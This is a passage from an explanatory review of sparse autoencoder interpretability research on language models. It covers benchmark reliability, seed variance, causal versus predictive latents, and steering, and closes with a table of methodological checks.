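The handicapped SAEs are only partly random. When the atoms are fixed, the encoder can still learn when to activate each latent, and when the encoder is fixed, the atoms can still learn. Atoms that must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions can also change substantially. For example, an atom that starts at (1, 0) can move to (0.8, 0.6), which raises its similarity with a concept at (0, 1) from 0 to 0.6. The results don't show that trained atoms are meaningless, but an SAE can get nearly the same scores with much less freedom to learn, so the scores are weak evidence that it has found the right directions.

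*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* finds further problems in SAEBench, the standard set of tests. One of these tests, targeted probe perturbation, removes the latents most relevant to one category, such as a profession, and checks whether a classifier for that category gets worse by more than classifiers for related categories do. In one version of the test, the same SAE's score varied so much across random seeds that two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 to be reliably distinguishable, while the average score was only 0.094.

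Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men. It then measures how much of the bias disappears when it removes the latents for gender. On artificial data, 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher on this test than an oracle with the correct atoms and codes. When 500 latents were removed, scores on both tests fell as SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B learned more.

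Predicting labels from a few latents worked better, and its scores tracked the true quality of artificial dictionaries fairly well. But when the classifier could use 16 latents, almost every trained SAE reached 99 per cent accuracy on the concepts it had room to learn, even though the average similarity between atoms and true concepts ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. It is therefore easier to reject a bad dictionary with this test than to identify an excellent one.

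Small improvements are particularly hard to measure. When the paper compared four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each, only 7 of 34 measures showed differences between the variants larger than chance would explain, and four of those 7 measured reconstruction. On many of the other measures, a different variant scored best with each seed. If a new SAE design wins by a small margin in a single run, the seed may be the reason.

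### What a latent predicts and what it changes

To learn whether a network uses a latent, researchers have to change the latent and see how the output responds, because the latent's activity alone can be misleading. Suppose two concepts have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and almost always occur together at the same strength, but only the second affects the output. A latent for the first concept then predicts the output almost perfectly, with a regression slope of about 1. Yet a small change to that latent has no effect on the output, because the dot product of its direction with the output's gradient is (1, 0) · (0, 1) = 0.

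*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) argues that the scores researchers use to find latents behind a behaviour are a limited guide to the effects of intervening. Ordinary prompts only show how the output changes along the directions in which activations naturally vary, while an intervention can move activations in other directions. How often a latent is active is also a poor guide to its causal importance. Across 20 SAEs, *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.24 between a latent's frequency and whether it counted as causally important. The correlation was negative in three of the four types of SAE and strongly positive in TopK, which the paper attributes partly to how it estimated importance.

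Even a latent that matters may not have a consistent effect. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, took latents from three types of SAE for Gemma-2-2B. They removed each latent in up to 64 contexts, recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed, and checked whether that latent's changes pointed in a common direction. Removing a latent always subtracts the same atom, scaled by the latent's value, but the later layers process this subtraction differently in each context.

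The latents tested almost never had a single consistent direction of effect. Among latents chosen for their role in recalling which country a city is in, 10,632 were active in enough contexts to analyse, and only 25 of these had a consistent direction. Depending on the type of SAE, between 14 and 36 per cent had effects with some low-dimensional structure. Of the 239 latents active across tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, only 3 had a consistent direction.

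The network may still use a latent whose effect is inconsistent. A latent that helps with copying, for example, should raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so no single direction could describe its effect. Hoang and colleagues also removed whole groups of these latents. In a task where the model had to learn from the prompt which words go with which label, removing nine TopK latents cut accuracy from 100 to 18 per cent, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 94 per cent on average. The selected groups did more damage than the matched ones in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, although the difference was only 2.6 percentage points for ReLU latents in the copying task.

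This is strong evidence that the model depends on something these groups encode. It doesn't show that each latent is a unit of the model's computation, because a different set of atoms spanning the same directions could pass the same test.

### Steering, and latents as hypotheses

Steering is the most visible success of SAEs. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues amplified a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) lists later uses of steering, including controlling when a model refuses a request and improving how it learns from examples in a prompt.

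Some latents steer a model much better than others. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each latent two scores, both based on the tokens that its atom promotes when passed directly to the model's output layer. The input score measures how well these tokens match the text that activates the latent, and the output score measures how well they match the latent's effect on what the model writes. In Gemma 2 models, latents with high output scores steered much better. Those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept. This isn't surprising, since the output score already measures an effect on the text, but it helps researchers discard latents that only detect a concept.

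*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly finds that the latents with the highest statistical scores aren't the best set for steering. Latents with atoms close to a linear classifier's direction for the behaviour tend to work about equally well, so the paper suggests including the split versions of a feature. If splitting has divided a concept among several latents, steering with only one would leave out part of the effect.

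Successful steering shows that a direction can change the model's behaviour, but the model may not normally produce the behaviour that way, especially if steering pushes the latent far above its usual values. Steering may not require an SAE either. Wu and colleagues found that prompting steered better than SAEs did, as did adding the difference between average activations with and without a concept. The handicapped SAEs also edited facts as well as ordinary SAEs did.

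A more modest defence of SAEs is that they only have to suggest what to look for. Paulo and Belrose call a dictionary a pragmatically useful decomposition, and Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task. On this view, it doesn't matter much whether a latent is one of the network's own units. If a latent suggests that a model recognises fictional court cases, for example, researchers can write new examples, train a classifier on them and intervene along the classifier's direction, without using the SAE again.

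This is a good argument when the aim is to find something, and unstable latents can help because each run may suggest new ideas. It doesn't support using SAEs to rule something out. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that listing all of a model's features could establish that the model will never lie, but a list of suggestions can't do that if every new seed and width adds to it. The argument also assumes that following up a suggestion takes little effort. If a dictionary produces thousands of plausible labels that have little to do with the network's computation, researchers still have most of the work to do.

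### Checks before drawing a conclusion

Each of the following checks can rule out a particular mistake:

| Check | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Train the same SAE on a randomised network | That a score is evidence of learning, if the random network scores as well | Whether the trained network uses the latent |
| Train with several seeds | That the latent is a unique unit, if other runs divide the same directions differently | Whether a stable latent is correct |
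| Vary the width and architecture | That a gap or a split belongs to the network, if it appears in only some dictionaries | Assumptions that all the SAEs share |
| Test optimality on the data at hand | That the dictionary is optimal for these data, if it fails | Whether a dictionary that passes has the right features |
| Intervene, with matched controls | That the latent only accompanies a behaviour, if changing it changes the behaviour | Whether other directions would work as well |

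A random network is a useful baseline only if researchers compare more than average scores. They should also compare how many different tokens activate the latents, because Heap and colleagues found that trained and random networks differed on this measure.

Testing whether SAEs learn the same latents from different seeds requires checking that the seeds actually differ. Paulo and Belrose learned from the team behind Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection of SAEs, that every SAE in it started from the same seed. Agreement between those SAEs, for instance across layers, may therefore come partly from their shared starting point. When individual latents don't match across runs, researchers can compare the subspaces those latents span before treating them as noise.

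Optimality tests are most useful when a dictionary is applied to text unlike its training data. The GPT-2-small SAE passed Dorrell's tests on ordinary English but failed them on Python code, where apparent dependencies between latents would have been misleading. The tests need no human labels, but passing them is only weak evidence about rare latents.

Hoang and colleagues' experiments are a good template for interventions. When they removed groups of latents, they added the SAE's original reconstruction error back to the activation, so that only the chosen latents changed. As a control, they repeated the removal with 20 sets of other latents matched for frequency and strength. Experiments meant to establish a latent's general role should test the intervention in many contexts, because a large effect in one prompt may point in a different direction in the next. Steering experiments should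 also compare the intervention with prompting and with a simple difference of average activations.
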